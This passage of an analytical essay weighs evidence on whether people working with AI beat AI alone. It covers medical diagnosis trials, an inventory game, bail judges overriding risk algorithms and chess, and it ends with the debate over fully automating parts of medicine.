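A larger trial used a newer model and more realistic questions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used 100 cases based on messages in which family doctors and other generalists had asked specialists for advice. A panel of physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm it would do to take a wrong one or leave out a necessary one. The researchers then asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

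Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still below many AI systems working alone. In a typical case, they exchanged fewer than two messages with GPT-5.4, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The score penalizes inappropriate actions, so the improvement isn't just due to the combined plans being longer.

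That calculation is the best sign in these trials that physicians and a strong AI still know different things. But it describes a partnership in which physicians add ideas and can't reject the AI's, even though they were there to provide judgement. They lost points mainly by using that judgement to reject the AI's ideas.

Other recent studies are less informative because they didn't test physicians and AI working together. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a language model in a study published in Science in April 2026 identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Both results show that AI is now often more accurate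 than physicians, but not whether a physician could have improved on the AI's diagnoses.

### Where people improved on the AI

An experiment with shop inventory did find synergy. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play a game based on the sales of three real products. In each period, a player ordered stock without knowing future demand. Unsold stock cost money and missing stock lost sales. A standard formula suggested an order, and in some versions a language model revised it and explained why. The researchers turned profits into a score:

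| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's and the model's suggestions | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the person alone and the model alone. The person "alone" was not fully unaided, because they still had the formula's advice. That is a sensible baseline for a company that already uses such formulas.

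People helped mostly when something unusual happened. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes failed to account for this, and players ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand, ordering fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. But when people could only give general guidance while the model placed the orders, they added nothing measurable, as the last row of the table shows.

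An average gain doesn't prove that anyone outperformed both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose the AI scores 50, a weak player 40 and a strong player 60. If the weak player copies the AI and the strong one ignores it, they score 50 and 60, an average of 55. That is higher than the AI's score and the players' unaided average, which are both 50, but neither player scored higher than the better of their own unaided score and the AI's.

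Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly because nobody played the same product both with and without the model. They proved instead that comparing the two groups gives a minimum for the share of people who gain from the combination. The comparison uses the higher of two scores, the player's and the AI's, for each player without the model. For example, if 70% of these higher scores are 50 or less, but only 30% of players with the model score 50 or less, then at least 40% of people must gain. In the real data the minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. But the average gain for individuals was clearly positive for only one of the three products, so some people probably lost by working with the model.

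Conversation may also make synergy easier. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Even a weak model that scored 39% alone raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

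Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which people received AI advice but couldn't reply. Those teams did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not account for all of the difference in results. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these gains may not carry over to one that gets nearly everything right.

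The analysis also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from using it, though they did no better alone. Employers may therefore need to choose or train people for this skill, rather than rely on whoever did the task best without AI.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom see how well the AI would have done alone. In bail decisions, for example, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will commit misconduct before trial, and a judge may override its recommendation. If the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed misconduct. A simple comparison of outcomes therefore covers only the people judges released.

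In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed methods to estimate the missing outcomes and applied them to data from one American city, beginning in October 2016. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than overrides chosen at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so the algorithm did miss something that a person could find. A rule against overrides would prevent these improvements. But if a court lets every judge override the algorithm, most of them will make worse decisions than the algorithm would.

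A court could let only the successful judges override the algorithm, but it would need a long record to identify them, since a judge with a few dozen overrides may just have been lucky. It would also have to explain why some judges have more discretion than others. Teaching the other judges what the best ones do might be easier to defend, though nobody has shown that it works.

Public pressure seems to make judges more cautious but no better at using an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

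### What happened in chess

Chess provides the longest-running comparison of people, computers and teams of both. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year Kasparov helped start "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed people and computers to compete in any combination. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. They were skilled at running several programs, noticing where the programs disagreed and deciding which lines to examine further. Kasparov later wrote that weak players with a good process had beaten both strong computers and strong players who used computers with a worse process.

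This became the standard story about human-AI partnership, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It comes from one tournament, and no entrant ran the winners' programs on the winners' computers without the winners' help. Since then, chess programs have become far stronger than any human player, and a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all games at the highest level end in draws. People still choose openings and direct the analysis, but they have little left to correct, and there is little recent evidence that they make the best programs stronger.

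Chess therefore fits the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Partnerships won while people could still recognize some of the computer's errors, and the advantage faded as the errors became rarer and harder to spot. Other kinds of work may differ. A chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a diagnostic system lacks whatever a patient forgot to mention. Chess also has an agreed way to decide who won, which bail decisions and medicine often lack.

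### What an accuracy score leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a person may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the person prevents rare and very harmful errors. For example, in 10,000 cases, an AI alone might make 200 ordinary mistakes and 10 disastrous ones, while an AI working with a person might make 260 ordinary mistakes and 4 disastrous ones. The partnership would be less accurate, at 97.4% instead of 97.9%, but still the better choice if a disastrous mistake is more than ten times as harmful as an ordinary one.

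A typical trial could not detect this. In 600 cases, the expected number of disasters is 0.6 for the AI alone and 0.24 for the partnership, so each would probably have none. Researchers also cannot assume that people prevent disasters, because few of Schlicker and colleagues' participants recognized that their AI had begun to fail. To settle the question, a hospital would have to collect rare errors from many sites or test people on cases selected because they are dangerous.

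Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. An AI that is right for 92% of 900 patients and 72% of another 100 is right for 90% overall. A partnership that is right for 89% of both groups has a lower average but is much more accurate for the smaller group. A partnership could just as easily raise the average while making more errors in the smaller group, so it matters that the successful bail judges improved fairness as well as accuracy.

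Consent also matters in choosing between partnership and full automation. A patient may be glad to have software read a scan but want a person to discuss whether to stop treatment, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that preference. A defendant usually can't choose, so the public has more reason to demand that somebody answer for the decision. Existing rules are also not designed for full automation. epocrates notes that American health care has no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are based on having a human supervisor.

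Automation has a clearer advantage in labour and expense. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians with AI spent more than ten minutes on each case and did no better than the AI alone. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system also chose tests with lower estimated costs than physicians did, although only in a simulation. Partnerships can save labour too. The MASAI trial cut radiologists' readings by 44%, with a radiologist still making every decision.

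### The case for full automation

In a recent paper in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use it, in five kinds of mental work, according to the text published by Khosla Ventures. These include questioning patients, working out possible diagnoses and choosing tests. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the four expect such systems to be ready for some workflows by 2030.

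Their main reason is that, as described above, once the AI is consistently better, a person who can change its answers will change too many of them. They also expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who depend on it may lose their skills. If they are right, insisting on a person in the loop would be reassuring but would lead to more deaths.

Two findings by Wu and colleagues strengthen the argument. First, a second AI can do some of the checking that people are supposed to do. Having one model review another's plan reduced harm when the final reviewer was strong, and mixing models from different companies worked better than having a model review itself. Second, the alternative to AI is often no specialist, and doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the same cases, a higher rate than for any AI they tested.

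Critics have challenged both the evidence that AI has surpassed human doctors and the people presenting it. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that others contradict the conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026). He points to research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Medical Economics notes that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the AI company that Neal Khosla runs.

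The financial interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Whyte's point about patients is more serious. When a hospital removes the physician, the patient has to work with the AI instead, deciding which symptoms to mention and whether to believe the answer. A fair trial would then compare physicians using AI with patients using AI, and none of the three-way trials above did. Emanuel replies that the paper is a forecast about AI four years from now. That is a reasonable defense of the paper, but it gives a hospital no grounds for removing physicians today.

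### The case for partnership

The strongest case for partnership requires only that people know some things the AI doesn't, and that someone finds a way to use that knowledge, even if the AI is better overall. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had useful ideas that GPT-5.4 lacked, the inventory players noticed lost orders, and a tenth of the judges saw something the algorithm had missed. At the German news site, the editor did better than the algorithm on days with surprising news. On this view, the poor average results come from the usual design, in which an AI makes a complete decision and a person can then change it for the worse.

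In better designs, people can gather the facts and leave the AI to reason from them, add to the AI's plan without being able to delete from it, or take only the cases where they have a record of doing better. None of these designs requires a physician to outperform the AI in every kind of case, and some would give people less authority than they have now. That makes them hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's position. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

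Physicians are also valuable for more than their decisions. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a skill many doctors thought would remain human. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) argues that physicians bring much more than diagnosis and choice of treatment, and that patients will continue to value it.

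This is a good reason to keep physicians, but a weaker reason to let them overrule a more accurate AI. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, comfort a patient and help with a hard choice without having made the diagnosis. The two sides disagree most about cases where the physician wants to reject the AI's answer but can't say what it has missed. The evidence from the bail judges suggests that most people who do this will be wrong, but a few will be right more often than the machine. An institution can't tell them apart unless it records overrides and outcomes.
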